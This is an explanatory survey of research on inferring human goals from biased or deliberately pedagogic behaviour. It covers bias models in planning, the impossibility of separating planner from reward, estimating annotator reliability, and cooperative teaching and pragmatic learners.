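Noise is also the wrong model for errors that consistently go in the same direction, like those of the smoker who wishes to quit. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) adds the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long things take. In its example, a student starts writing a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline.

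Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured what such biases do to inference. They used simulated humans because researchers can't assign a bias to a real person, and can't look up her true reward function to check the answer. Their starting point was the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state for someone who plans perfectly:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ].

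The sum runs over possible next states s′. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states, for the best available action. A program can find the values by applying the equation repeatedly until they stop changing. Each bias alters one part of the equation.

| Part of the equation | Bias | How the simulated human plans |
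|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Boltzmann noise | averages over actions, giving better ones more weight, and chooses noisily |
| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control | raises each probability to the power n and rescales; a large n makes the likeliest outcome look certain |
| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | inflates the probability of good outcomes (ω above 0) or bad ones (ω below 0) |
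| Reward | Prospect bias | feels gains and losses on a logarithmic scale, with losses multiplied by c |
| Sum of reward and future value | Extremal | cares about the best single moment instead of the total |
| Discounting | Myopic discount | uses a smaller γ |
| Discounting | Myopic value iteration | plans only h steps ahead |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | divides reward plus future value V by 1 + kV |

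Chan and colleagues tested these humans in three settings. The first was a set of 20 random decision problems with ten states, two actions and 64 possible goals, in which the learner watched for 3, 15 or 30 steps. The second was a five-by-five grid of ice with 25 possible goals, where one move in five did not go as intended and falling into a hole carried a penalty of 10. The third was a driving simulator in which a driver merged between two slower cars, and the goals differed in how much she cared about maintaining her speed.

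The main measure was log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner finally assigns to the true goal. A learner that is certain and right scores 0. One that ignores the human and assigns equal probability to all 64 goals scores ln 64, or about 4.16, so a higher score means the learner did worse than if it had ignored the human.

### When the learner mistakes bias for noise

The learner assumed that humans followed a Boltzmann model with β = 10, but the humans it watched had other biases. In the random problems and in the driving simulator, this mistake did far more harm than the biases did when the learner knew about them. In some cases the learner would have done better to keep its prior.

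Chan and colleagues chart these losses without stating the values, but a small example shows how watching someone can be worse than ignoring her. A diner prefers either a vegetarian café or a doughnut shop, with equal probability. If she prefers doughnuts, she always gets them. If she prefers the café, she sets out for it but half the time gives in to temptation and gets doughnuts. One learner models this correctly. Another uses the Boltzmann formula with β = 3 and a value gap of 1, which gives only a 5% chance that she ends up in the wrong place.

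| Learner | Log loss after 1 outing | Log loss after 10 outings |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores her | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Treats lapses as noise | 0.80 | 1.93 |
| Knows that she gives in half the time | 0.48 | 0.004 |

More data improves the inferences of a learner that models temptation and worsens those of a learner that doesn't. If a café-lover happens to have doughnuts on six of ten outings, the learner that doesn't model temptation infers that this person almost certainly prefers doughnuts. The learner that models temptation can rule that out from the other four outings, because a doughnut-lover would never have gone to the café.

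Similarly, in the gridworld, a human who plans only four steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because she never considers the larger one further away. A learner that models her as merely noisy infers that the far reward can't be worth much more than the near one.

However, a model of the bias can be fairly rough and still be useful. In many of the random problems, a learner that knew the type of bias but had the wrong parameter value still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. A learner that confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a low γ and a short planning horizon, also did better than one that ignored short-sightedness.

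### When bias helps

The other, stranger main result is that a learner with the right model of the human could infer the goal better from a biased human than from a perfectly rational one. This happened for at least one setting of every bias except prospect bias. With 30 steps of behaviour from the random problems, optimism at ω = 3.16 gave the best inference, followed by the "illusion of control" at n = 0.1 and Boltzmann noise at β = 10. (The name "illusion of control" is misleading when n is below 1, because the human then thinks outcomes are more random than they are.) The improvements were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

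That comparison used the best setting of each bias. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. The comparison is therefore evidence that some amount of bias can help, but not that a typical person's biases do.

The explanation involves mutual information, which measures how much the human's behaviour reduces the learner's uncertainty about the goal:

I(θ; behaviour) = H(θ) − H(θ | behaviour).

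A rational human takes the best action for her goal. If the same action is best under every goal, the learner cannot infer her goal from her behaviour. A bias can make her act differently under different goals, which lets the learner tell the goals apart.

Chan and colleagues' proof uses a human with two options, worth θ and 0. Suppose θ is either 1 or 2. A rational human always takes the first option, so the mutual information is zero. A Boltzmann-rational human with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if θ = 1 and 88% of the time if θ = 2. A learner that knows these probabilities exactly can infer θ from how often the human takes the first option. This works for any number of positive values of θ, since each gives a different probability, so a noisy human can be more informative than a rational one by an arbitrarily large margin.

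But the learner in the proof sees the human's whole policy, including the probabilities. A real learner sees only individual choices, and one choice in this example carries about 0.026 bits of the 1 bit it needs. It would have to watch at least 38 choices, and in practice more, to learn something the human could communicate in one deliberate gesture.

Short-sighted drivers reveal more per observation. The driver in the simulator planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead and had one of four possible goals. The last column of the table is the exponential of minus the log loss, which is the geometric mean of the probability given to the true goal.

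| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Information gained | Typical probability of the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 | 25% |

The driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever her goal, so the learner's probability for her true goal stays at its initial 25%. With a shorter horizon, she merges if she cares little about speed but overtakes the car in front if she cares a lot. If she overtakes under two of the four goals, seeing what she does gives the learner ln 2, or 0.693, nats of information. If she overtakes under only one, it gives 0.562 nats on average. The measured gains match these figures almost exactly, so the whole benefit seems to come from seeing whether she merges or overtakes.

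A second inference method, which returns a single estimate of the weights, produced the same ranking. The cosine similarity between the estimated and true weights was 0.999, 0.940 and 0.350 for the three horizons. However, the researchers started the method's search from the true weights, which a real learner would not know.

The driver reveals her taste for speed by going off the road, so more information doesn't mean a better outcome for her. Chan and colleagues argue that the learner needs θ, even though it could do well by copying a rational human, because copying breaks down when circumstances change. They construct a case where the best action never depends on θ in the original environment but does in new ones, so watching a rational human in the original environment teaches the learner nothing about θ. They even suggest training people to demonstrate tasks short-sightedly. All of this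 assumes that the learner knows precisely how the human errs, which no learner knows at the start.

### Why behaviour alone can't separate errors from goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observation lets a learner infer both the human's errors and her goal without further assumptions. They model the human as a reward function R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, habits and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the human if p(R) equals her actual policy.

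Even if the learner knows the teacher's policy completely, and so can predict everything she will do in every state, it can't tell what she wants. A planner that ignores its input and always returns her policy would produce that policy from any reward function. For example, if she always adds tomatoes at the choice described above, this planner returns that choice whether her reward function favours tomatoes or penalises them.

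| Planner | Reward function | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the best action | Soup is good | She wants soup and cooks it. |
| Anti-rational: picks the worst action | Soup is bad | She hates soup and always does what she will like least. |
| Indifferent: same action regardless | Anything, even zero | She adds tomatoes whatever she wants. |

All three explanations predict her behaviour perfectly, but they call for very different help. A learner that believed she was anti-rational would try to keep soup away from her. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an existing theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the learner does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible.

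The ambiguity that Ng and Russell described in 2000 is milder than the one caused by not knowing the human's planner. Part of it is harmless, because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Observing an optimal human in enough different environments resolves the rest. If her planner is unknown, more environments don't necessarily help, since the anti-rational explanation, that she chooses the worst actions for the opposite reward, can fit her behaviour in all of them.

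Preferring the simplest hypothesis, as scientists often do with this kind of problem, doesn't rule out the anti-rational soup-hater, even though she sounds contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner–reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and reason as follows.

1. Any pair that fits the human can be turned into her policy by running the planner on the reward function, which takes almost no extra code. Her policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits.
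2. From her policy, a few more lines of code produce a degenerate pair, for example the indifferent planner with a reward of zero everywhere. Another is a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward, combined with a reward function that pays 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.
4. Changing the sign of the reward function, and having the planner change it back, also takes only a few characters. The true pair and its exact opposite are about equally complex.

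These steps depend on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true pair has a one-character name. The argument is therefore limited to languages that can express the basic operations briefly.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. A true account of a person's biases would have to include a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, but people from different cultures disagree about that, and even the same person can disagree with themselves on different days. The argument is plausible, but they acknowledge that it is a conjecture. Their most worrying conclusion doesn't depend on it, because a tie in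 complexity between a goal and its opposite is already a serious problem.

The Boltzmann formula has a version of the same ambiguity. Its probabilities depend on β multiplied by value, so they stay the same if both change sign. A human with β = 3 who wants soup and a human with β = −3 who wants to avoid it behave identically. Researchers exclude the second by requiring β to be positive, an assumption that is very reasonable but can't be inferred from the data.

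### Two ways out, and a test of both

People can judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that humans share what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. A learner would need such assumptions too. Shah and colleagues tested two candidates, both of which also assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks.

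One assumption is that the learner already knows what the human wants on some tasks. It can learn her planner from how she pursues those known goals, then use the planner to infer her goals on other tasks. The other assumption is that she is close to optimal. The learner starts with a planner trained to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together until they fit her behaviour.

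The tests used random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or punishing squares. There were six kinds of simulated human: optimal, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, and two with hyperbolic discounting, one who foresaw her own temptations and one who didn't. Each had a noiseless and a noisy version. The learner represented the planner as a neural network and learned from 8,000 demonstrations. In the version with known goals, 7,000 of these included the rewards. The score is the reward earned by planning with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. The first two columns of figures average the individual scores that Shah and colleagues report for the six humans of each sort.

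| Learner | Noiseless humans | Noisy humans | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes she is optimal | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Assumes Boltzmann noise | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learns her planner from tasks with known goals | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learns her planner, starting from near-optimality | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Learns her planner with no such start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Uses an exact planner that suits an optimal human | 96% | 48% | 72% |

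The 3% is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Without either assumption, the learner found planners and rewards that were useless for helping her. With either one, it beat both standard fixed models on average.

Shah and colleagues were nevertheless disappointed, because the neural network planned poorly. An exact planner earned 98% of the maximum when the human was optimal, about ten points more than either learning method, and they concluded that the loss from poor planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the human's biases. Their figures support that conclusion only for noiseless humans. With noisy humans, the exact planner fell to 48%, far below the learning methods. A fair comparison would have used an exact planner that allowed for noise, but the results don't include one. The humans were also simulated, each with a single bias that stayed the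 same across tasks, and real people may well plan differently when cooking than when driving.

### Estimating how reliable a teacher is

A more modest approach keeps the Boltzmann formula and estimates β. A smaller form of the same problem remains, because only the product of β and the reward gap affects behaviour. Someone who chooses the better option 88% of the time might have β = 2 and a gap of 1, or β = 1 and a gap of 2. The procedure in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) therefore first recovers the goal parameter multiplied by β, then estimates β by maximum likelihood and divides it out.

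To separate the two, something has to fix the scale. If the learner knows the gap for some choices, it can calculate β from the proportion p of them that the human gets right:

β = ln(p / (1 − p)) / gap.

This is again the "known goals on some tasks" assumption. Crowdsourcing platforms use it when they mix in test questions with known answers, though these questions cost money and aren't always available.

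With many teachers, the learner can also compare them with one another. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate the rewards of a set of items and the β of each worker from pairwise comparisons alone. β ranges from −1, for a saboteur who reverses her answers, through 0, for someone who clicks at random, to 1. Their algorithm alternates between raising β for workers whose choices agree with the current reward estimates and re-estimating the rewards with more weight on those workers. They fix the scale by setting the average reward to zero and its spread to one. This doesn't fix the sign, so they need a further assumption, such as that most workers are honest, to rule out the solution in which all the rewards are reversed and the honest workers are the saboteurs.

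On real data the gain was small. In one dataset, 4,091 workers had made about 250,000 judgements of which of two faces was older. The new method ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, against 79.01% for a plain Bradley–Terry model that treats all workers alike. In a smaller set of judgements about the difficulty of reading passages, the figures were 69.59% and 68.04%, and an older method that also models reliability scored slightly higher, at 70.02%. The gain on faces was probably so small because the people who compiled that dataset had already used test questions to remove unreliable workers. When Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers and saboteurs, up to 44% of the total, the plain model got much worse, while the methods that estimate β declined far less. Estimating β seems to help mainly when some teachers are very bad. With few comparisons and no saboteurs, the extra parameters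 made results slightly worse.

A single β per person may still be too crude. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) makes β depend on the type of feedback. A person may be clumsy at steering a robot but good at saying which of two movements she prefers. A robot that models this difference can ask her for comparisons, while one that assumes she is rational at everything learns the wrong reward from her demonstrations. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) lets β vary with the state, so a person can be skilled in some situations and not in others. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gives each feature of each question its own β to represent what the person pays attention to, with zero meaning that she ignored the feature. The robot sets these values before it asks, so they are assumptions about her attention, not measurements.

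Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary β from one comparison to the next. A language model acts as judge and estimates the probability D that the annotator's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The weight on that comparison is then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D))),

where t is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls once D passes it. A comparison with β near zero has almost no effect on training, because the formula treats it as a random choice.

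They tested this on about 29,000 questions designed to provoke biases, with simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained in the ordinary way, with a fixed β, chose the correct answer 1.8% of the time. With the adjusted β, it did so 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. Other fixed values of β didn't help, because when 75% of the labels favour the biased answer, the best fit gives that answer the higher reward for any positive β. Changing β only changes the size of the gap between the two rewards.

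The results depend mostly on how well the judge recognises each bias. Correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that it recognised with more than 85% accuracy, but by one point at most for the four types on which it was close to guessing. The researchers had corrected the judge with 20 labelled examples of each bias, reversing its verdicts where it was consistently wrong, so this method also used known answers. Lowering β can only discard a biased answer, whereas a learner with a correct model of the bias could have learned something from it, as the learner that understood the diner did from her doughnuts.

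## Deliberate teaching and how a learner should read it

The error models so far describe a human who acts as though nobody were learning from her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predicted that people would act differently if a machine's later help depended on what it learned from them, but their evidence came from programs playing both parts. In the same year, Ho, Littman and colleagues tested a similar idea on people in *Showing versus Doing* (2016). In their example, someone cooking chicken alone washes her hands after touching the raw meat. If a beginner is watching, she makes sure the beginner sees her do it, so the beginner learns that raw chicken must not touch other food.

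### What people do when a learner is watching

Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people online for each of two experiments. In the simpler experiment, participants steered a marker across a grid with three possible goals, and the researchers told them which goal held the reward. The "Do" group earned a bonus for reaching that goal. The "Show" group earned a bonus that depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves.

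To reach one of the goals, a participant could go up and then right, or right and then up. Going up first is more informative, because a marker that starts by going right could also be heading for another goal. On the three trials where the partner could learn something from the route, the Show group took the more informative one 1.82 times on average, and the Do group 1.05 times. This is a little surprising, because the marker's arrival revealed the goal whichever route it took.

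Participants in the other experiment had more to teach. The grid had tiles in three colours, and each colour was either safe or cost 2 points per step. White tiles were always safe, and reaching a yellow tile earned 10 points. All participants knew which colours were safe. Those in the Show group also knew that another person would watch their route and then cross a different grid with the same colours, and that they would earn that person's points as well as their own.

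The Do group took efficient routes. The Show group wandered over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and crossed back and forth between two safe colours.

| | Do | Show |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of colours visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of coloured tiles, once on the first one | 82% | 87% |
| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

Both groups won about the same number of points, since a detour over safe tiles loses no points in this game. The experiment therefore shows that people will teach when teaching doesn't lower their score.

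*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) added a task in which teaching could lose points. Participants lost 1 point for each step and 10 for each red tile. Green tiles could make the marker jump over the next tile. "Strong" ones did so three times in four, and "weak" ones one time in four. All 80 participants knew which kind they had, and about half had to convey it to a partner, gaining or losing 50 points depending on the partner's answer. These teachers jumped more often than the other participants, and the odds that a given jump risked landing on red were about 2.7 times as high.

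A player who jumps over a red tile loses 2.5 points on average from a strong green tile and 7.5 from a weak one. Someone who tries the jump probably believes that the green tile is strong, and a partner can infer this even if the jump fails. Ho and colleagues also simulated a teacher who expects her partner to count successful jumps and ignore intentions. She jumped more than usual but took no extra risks. The human teachers did take extra risks, and they seem to have expected their partners to think about what they were trying to do.

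Deliberate teaching helped observers learn. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) showed the 464 demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment to new people and asked them which colours were safe. They told some of these observers, whether or not it was true, that the demonstrator knew they were watching and was trying to show them the safe colours. A demonstration from the Show group multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.5, while being told that the demonstrator was teaching multiplied them by only 1.14. An observer who would otherwise get 75% right would get about 82% right with real teaching and 77% with the instruction.

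The instruction raised observers' confidence by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as real teaching did (3.3 points), but it improved their accuracy much less. It did not help detectably more when the demonstrator really had been teaching, which is when it should be most useful. In the jumping task, demonstrations by teachers more than doubled the odds of a correct answer, but telling observers about the teaching made no difference. Ho and colleagues suggest that the task had too few possible answers for the instruction to matter. These experiments provide good evidence that people teach, but weaker evidence that observers learn more when they know they are being taught.

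Children sometimes respond more strongly to an action when they think an adult is teaching them. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues analyse an experiment by Butler and Markman in which an adult, while tidying up, put a block on some paper clips, which stuck to it. Four-year-olds who heard "Look, watch this" later tried harder to pick up clips with similar blocks than children who saw the same action done silently. A silent but deliberate placement had no more effect than an accidental drop. Ho and colleagues explain that putting the block on the clips does nothing for the tidying, so a child who thinks the adult is only tidying treats it as noise, while a child who thinks the adult is teaching has a reason to take it seriously.

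A machine can benefit from teaching even if it isn't designed to account for it. When Ho and colleagues gave the coloured-tile routes to a standard IRL program, which assumes no teaching, it inferred the tiles' values more accurately from the Show group's routes.

### A reward for being understood

In the original model of this behaviour, the teacher chooses a whole route according to what it will teach and ignores the points it will cost her. The 2018 model includes both considerations by giving the human a modified reward for each action:

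R(s, a, s′) + κ [ b′(θ) − b(θ) ]

Here b(θ) is the learner's belief in the true goal before the action, and b′(θ) is its belief afterwards. The number κ sets how much the teacher cares about being understood. When κ = 0, she just does the task. When κ = 10, a detour that loses 2 points is worthwhile if it raises the learner's belief in the true goal by more than 0.2. Without discounting, the rewards for changing the learner's belief along a route add up to κ times the overall change, so only the final belief affects their total.

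The human has to plan over the learner's belief as well as the marker's position to maximise this reward. A human who plans over positions alone would return to a tile only by mistake, but one who also plans over the learner's belief may return deliberately, because that belief has changed since the first visit.

CIRL has no κ because its human values the learner's belief only for the reward it leads to. In the coloured-tile experiment, the partner's points provided the same incentive, so κ is best understood as a shortcut. The human assigns a fixed value to being understood instead of working out what her partner will do on a grid she has never seen.

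Ho and colleagues compared this model with one in which the learner learns nothing from the human's actions, so the human has no reason to teach. The teaching model fitted the Show group significantly better for seven of the eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours, but fitted the Do group significantly better for only one. Noise does not explain the detours well. In the 2016 analysis, the ordinary planner fitted the Show group worse than a teaching model did, even when the researchers set its randomness to whatever level fitted best.

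### Literal and pedagogic players in the park

The human in this model teaches a learner that assumes she is just doing the task. If the learner realises she is teaching, it should interpret her actions differently, which may give her a reason to change them again. Milli and Dragan (2019), who later reused the coloured-tile data to compare different kinds of learner, illustrate this process in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* with a choice between grass and pavement.

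A human crosses a park while a learner watches. Pavement is always allowed, but only the human knows whether grass is. She has no preference between the two surfaces, and the learner starts with even odds that grass is allowed. The table describes four players, assuming that a teacher chooses each action with probability proportional to the probability the learner will assign to the truth after seeing it.

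| Player | Assumption about the other player | Behaviour in the park |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | none | if grass is allowed, takes either surface with probability 1/2; otherwise takes pavement |
| Literal learner | the human is literal | after pavement, gives "grass allowed" a probability of 1/3 |
| Pedagogic human | the learner is literal | if grass is allowed, takes it with probability 3/4; otherwise takes pavement |
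| Pragmatic learner | the human is pedagogic | after pavement, gives "grass allowed" a probability of 1/5 |

The literal learner gets 1/3 from Bayes' rule. A literal human takes pavement half the time if grass is allowed and always if it is forbidden, so after seeing her take pavement, the learner calculates the probability that grass is allowed as (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3. If she takes the grass, the learner is certain that it is allowed.

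Suppose that grass is allowed and the human wants the learner to know. A literal learner would assign the truth a probability of 1 after seeing her take the grass and 1/3 after seeing her take the pavement. She chooses in proportion to these probabilities, so she takes the grass three-quarters of the time. The pragmatic learner accounts for this, so after seeing her take the pavement, its belief in "grass allowed" is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1) = 1/5.

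The players can repeat this indefinitely. At each step, a player replaces the other's last number x with x / (1 + x), which increases 1/x by one. The numbers therefore run 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, ..., alternating between human and learner. After k rounds, a human who may walk on the grass takes pavement with probability 1/(2(k + 1)), and a learner who sees her do so gives "grass allowed" a probability of 1/(2k + 3).

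A learner that has to guess the rule will say "forbidden" after seeing pavement at every level. It guesses right 75% of the time with a literal human and 87.5% with a pedagogic one, so all the improvement comes from the human's teaching. The pragmatic interpretation matters when the learner acts on its probabilities. Suppose that cutting across the grass earns it 10 points if grass is allowed and loses it 3 if grass is forbidden. It should then cut across only if the probability that grass is allowed is above 3/13, or about 23%. After seeing pavement, a literal learner will cut across, while a pragmatic learner will stay off the grass, which is the right choice if the human is in fact pedagogic.

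The proportional rule describes an imperfect teacher. A perfect teacher would take the grass whenever it was allowed, as the pedagogic human does in Milli and Dragan's version of the example. A learner who saw the teacher take the pavement would then be certain that grass was forbidden, so the players would reach in one round the certainty that the proportional rule only approaches.

### Where the recursion leads

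The recursion comes from psychology. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe teaching as two linked problems. The teacher has to choose the data d that will help the learner infer a concept h, and the learner has to infer the concept knowing that the teacher chose the data to help:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

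With α = 1, these are the rules from the park. A larger α makes the teacher more selective. Ho and colleagues illustrate selection with the concept "even numbers". If someone draws three even numbers at random with replacement, the sequences 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202 are equally likely. A good teacher would choose 2, 18, 202, because a learner who saw 2, 2, 2 would probably think the concept was "the number 2".

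Shafto and colleagues contrast this kind of selection with two random processes. In weak sampling, someone picks any object at random and says whether it fits the concept. In strong sampling, someone picks at random from the objects that fit. In the park, a human using weak sampling might point at the pavement without looking and say that it is allowed. The learner's belief in "grass allowed" stays at 1/2, because the human was equally likely to do this under either rule. A literal human uses strong sampling, picking at random from the permitted surfaces, and the learner's belief falls to 1/3. With a teacher, it falls to 1/5 or lower. The learner sees pavement in every case, so its conclusions differ only because of how it thinks the human chose.

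To test the theory, Shafto and colleagues had people play both teacher and learner in games about rules, prototypes and causes, and the model fitted their choices well in all three. The examples in these games served only to teach, whereas a cook who teaches by cooking also has to produce a meal.

Later researchers use the term "cooperative inference" for the problem of finding a teacher and a learner who satisfy both equations. Milli and Dragan cite a proof that alternating between the equations converges for all discrete distributions. In the park, the alternation converges to a perfect code in which grass means "allowed" and pavement means "forbidden". But convergence is slow. Reducing the chance of a misleading walk on the pavement to 1% takes 49 rounds, which is further than people reason when they cross a park. According to *Communication in Action*, models of this kind get their predictive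 power from the first few levels.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, show that the alternation solves a problem in optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that began with the question of how to move a pile of earth into a new shape with the least effort. Here the teacher has to move probability from goals to actions. A plan is a table that gives the probability of each combination of goal and action. Its totals must match the prior probability of each goal and of each action. The cost of using an action for a goal is

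−log P_learner(goal | action) + the expense of the action,

so an action is cheap if it is easy to perform and leaves the learner confident of the right goal. The best plan minimises the average cost minus 1/λ times the plan's entropy, which measures how spread out the plan is. A small λ favours a spread-out plan, and a large λ favours one that uses a single action for each goal.

Sinkhorn scaling finds this plan by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of a table to the required totals. When λ = 1, one rescaling is the learner applying Bayes' rule and the other is the teacher choosing actions, so the players in the park were doing Sinkhorn scaling. This lets Wang and colleagues extend cooperative inference to any prior over goals and actions. They also prove that small changes in the players' priors or initial assumptions cause only small changes in the final plan, as long as a plan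 exists both before and after the change. If the initial table has no zeros, the plan varies smoothly.

These results are reassuring because two players never share exactly the same assumptions. But the changes can still be large in practice. Suppose that a literal human steps on forbidden grass by accident 1% of the time, and that she and the learner both know this. Each rescaling preserves the ratio (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.01) = 99. If p is the probability that the final teacher takes the surface that signals the truth, the process ends when

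(p / (1 − p))² = 99,

which makes p about 91%. A 1% slip rate has moved the final plan from a perfect code to one that misleads the learner 9% of the time. The teacher also now walks on forbidden grass 9% of the time, far more often than the literal human, because the proportional rule ranks actions only by what they teach and has no penalty for trespassing. With λ = 2, p rises to 99%. Wang and colleagues warn, however, that communication becomes unstable when the players select data too greedily.

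All of this assumes that the human and the learner see the same things. *Show or Tell?* (2020) describes a teaching game in which the two could perceive things differently. These differences affected teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance.

### Teaching while cooking

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, adapted Shafto's recursion to CIRL. As in any CIRL game, their human teaches only to get the meal right, but she also makes mistakes. At each turn she sees the learner's action and chooses her own by the Boltzmann formula:

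P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

Unlike in the usual formula, Q depends on b, the learner's current belief. Q is the total reward that the pair can expect after these actions, taking into account how the learner will act on what it infers from the teacher's. The learner uses the same probabilities in Bayes' rule to update its belief, then takes the action with the highest expected Q.

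The definition is circular. Calculating Q requires knowing how the learner will interpret the teacher's action, but that interpretation depends on how likely she is to take the action, which depends on Q. Fisac and colleagues look for values of Q that are consistent with the interpretation they produce. They start at the end of the game, when teaching can no longer improve the learner's future help, and work backwards one step at a time.

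The Boltzmann formula also prevents the breakdown described earlier, in which the human departs from the agreed plan and the learner can't update its belief. The formula gives every action a nonzero probability under every goal, so the learner can update after any action.

The cooking example has two recipes. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and toasted bread but no spinach. Salad needs chopped tomatoes, toasted bread and chopped spinach. Both players can chop and slice, but only the learner can purée or toast. The human wants soup, but the learner starts by believing she wants salad. On the second turn, she waits. A literal learner assumes she is acting as if it already knew the recipe, and never works out that she wants soup. A pragmatic learner reasons that if she wanted salad, she would have added spinach to confirm it, so it switches to soup.

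A simplified version of this turn, with numbers that are not from the paper, shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the learner is 90% sure she wants salad rather than soup, she can either add spinach or wait, β = 5, and the right dish is worth 1. The literal learner assumes that someone who wants salad would have no preference between adding spinach and waiting, because a helper who knew her goal would add the spinach itself. It therefore expects her to wait 50% of the time if she wants salad and 99.3% of the time if she wants soup. When she waits, the probability it assigns to soup rises only from 10% to 18%, so it makes salad.

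The pragmatic learner assumes she knows that if she waits, it will make soup. For someone who wants salad, waiting is then worth 0 and adding spinach is worth 1, so she would wait only 0.7% of the time. When the human does wait, the learner's belief in soup rises to 94% and it makes soup, as it assumed she expected. (A worse solution is also consistent, in which waiting means nothing and the learner makes salad anyway, and Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibrium may not be unique.)

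They also computed how often the pair would make the right dish given four recipes that the learner initially considered equally likely.

| Human | Human ignores what the learner infers, learner uses IRL | Pedagogic human, pragmatic learner |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| No errors | 71% | 100% |

A fairly error-prone human (β = 2.5) who teaches a pragmatic learner does about as well as a flawless human who doesn't teach. When β = 1, she makes so many mistakes that neither method does much better than choosing one of the four recipes at random.

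The human in this comparison was a program that followed the Boltzmann formula, and the learner knew its β exactly. The two columns differ in both the human and the learner, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the human's teaching and how much from the learner's interpretation of it. Fisac and colleagues rely on the earlier psychology research for evidence that people teach this way.

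### A learner that asks why it got this example

Sinkhorn scaling needs a table with a column for every goal, which is impossible when the goal is a list of weights that can take any value. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues therefore designed a different method in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021). In each round, the learner and the teacher see the same batch of examples, typically 20. The learner reports its prediction for each example, and the teacher picks the example that she thinks will bring the learner's weights closest to the true ones.

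An ordinary learner adjusts its weights to fit the chosen example better. The teacher-aware learner also considers why she chose that example instead of the others. Its update is

w_new = w − ηg − 2βη²(g − ḡ),

where w is its current list of weights and η is the size of an ordinary step. The gradient g gives the direction in which the error on the chosen example grows fastest, so subtracting ηg reduces that error. The average gradient over the batch is ḡ, with more weight on examples that the learner thinks the teacher was likely to choose. The last term therefore moves the weights in whatever direction distinguishes the chosen example from its likely rivals. Here β sets how selective the learner expects the teacher to be. With β = 0 it expects a random choice, and the formula reduces to ordinary learning.

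The teacher still thinks the learner is ordinary. In the terms used for the park, she is a pedagogic human who imagines a literal learner, but the real learner is pragmatic. The learner still interprets her correctly because its model of her includes this mistake.

Yuan and colleagues prove that in any single round, the teacher-aware learner makes at least as much progress as an ordinary learner that starts from the same weights, provided that the chosen example also looks best by the learner's own estimate, its advantage over the runner-up points towards the true weights, and β is large enough. If the batches also cover the data densely, and a learner that starts a round closer to the true weights always ends it closer, the teacher-aware learner converges at least as fast over the whole run, up to a small error. This guarantee is modest because it shows only that awareness won't hurt, and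 the learner can't check the condition involving the true weights. In simulations of regression, image classification and IRL, the benefit was much larger than the proof guarantees. The teacher-aware learner beat the ordinary one even when it could compare the chosen example with only one alternative.

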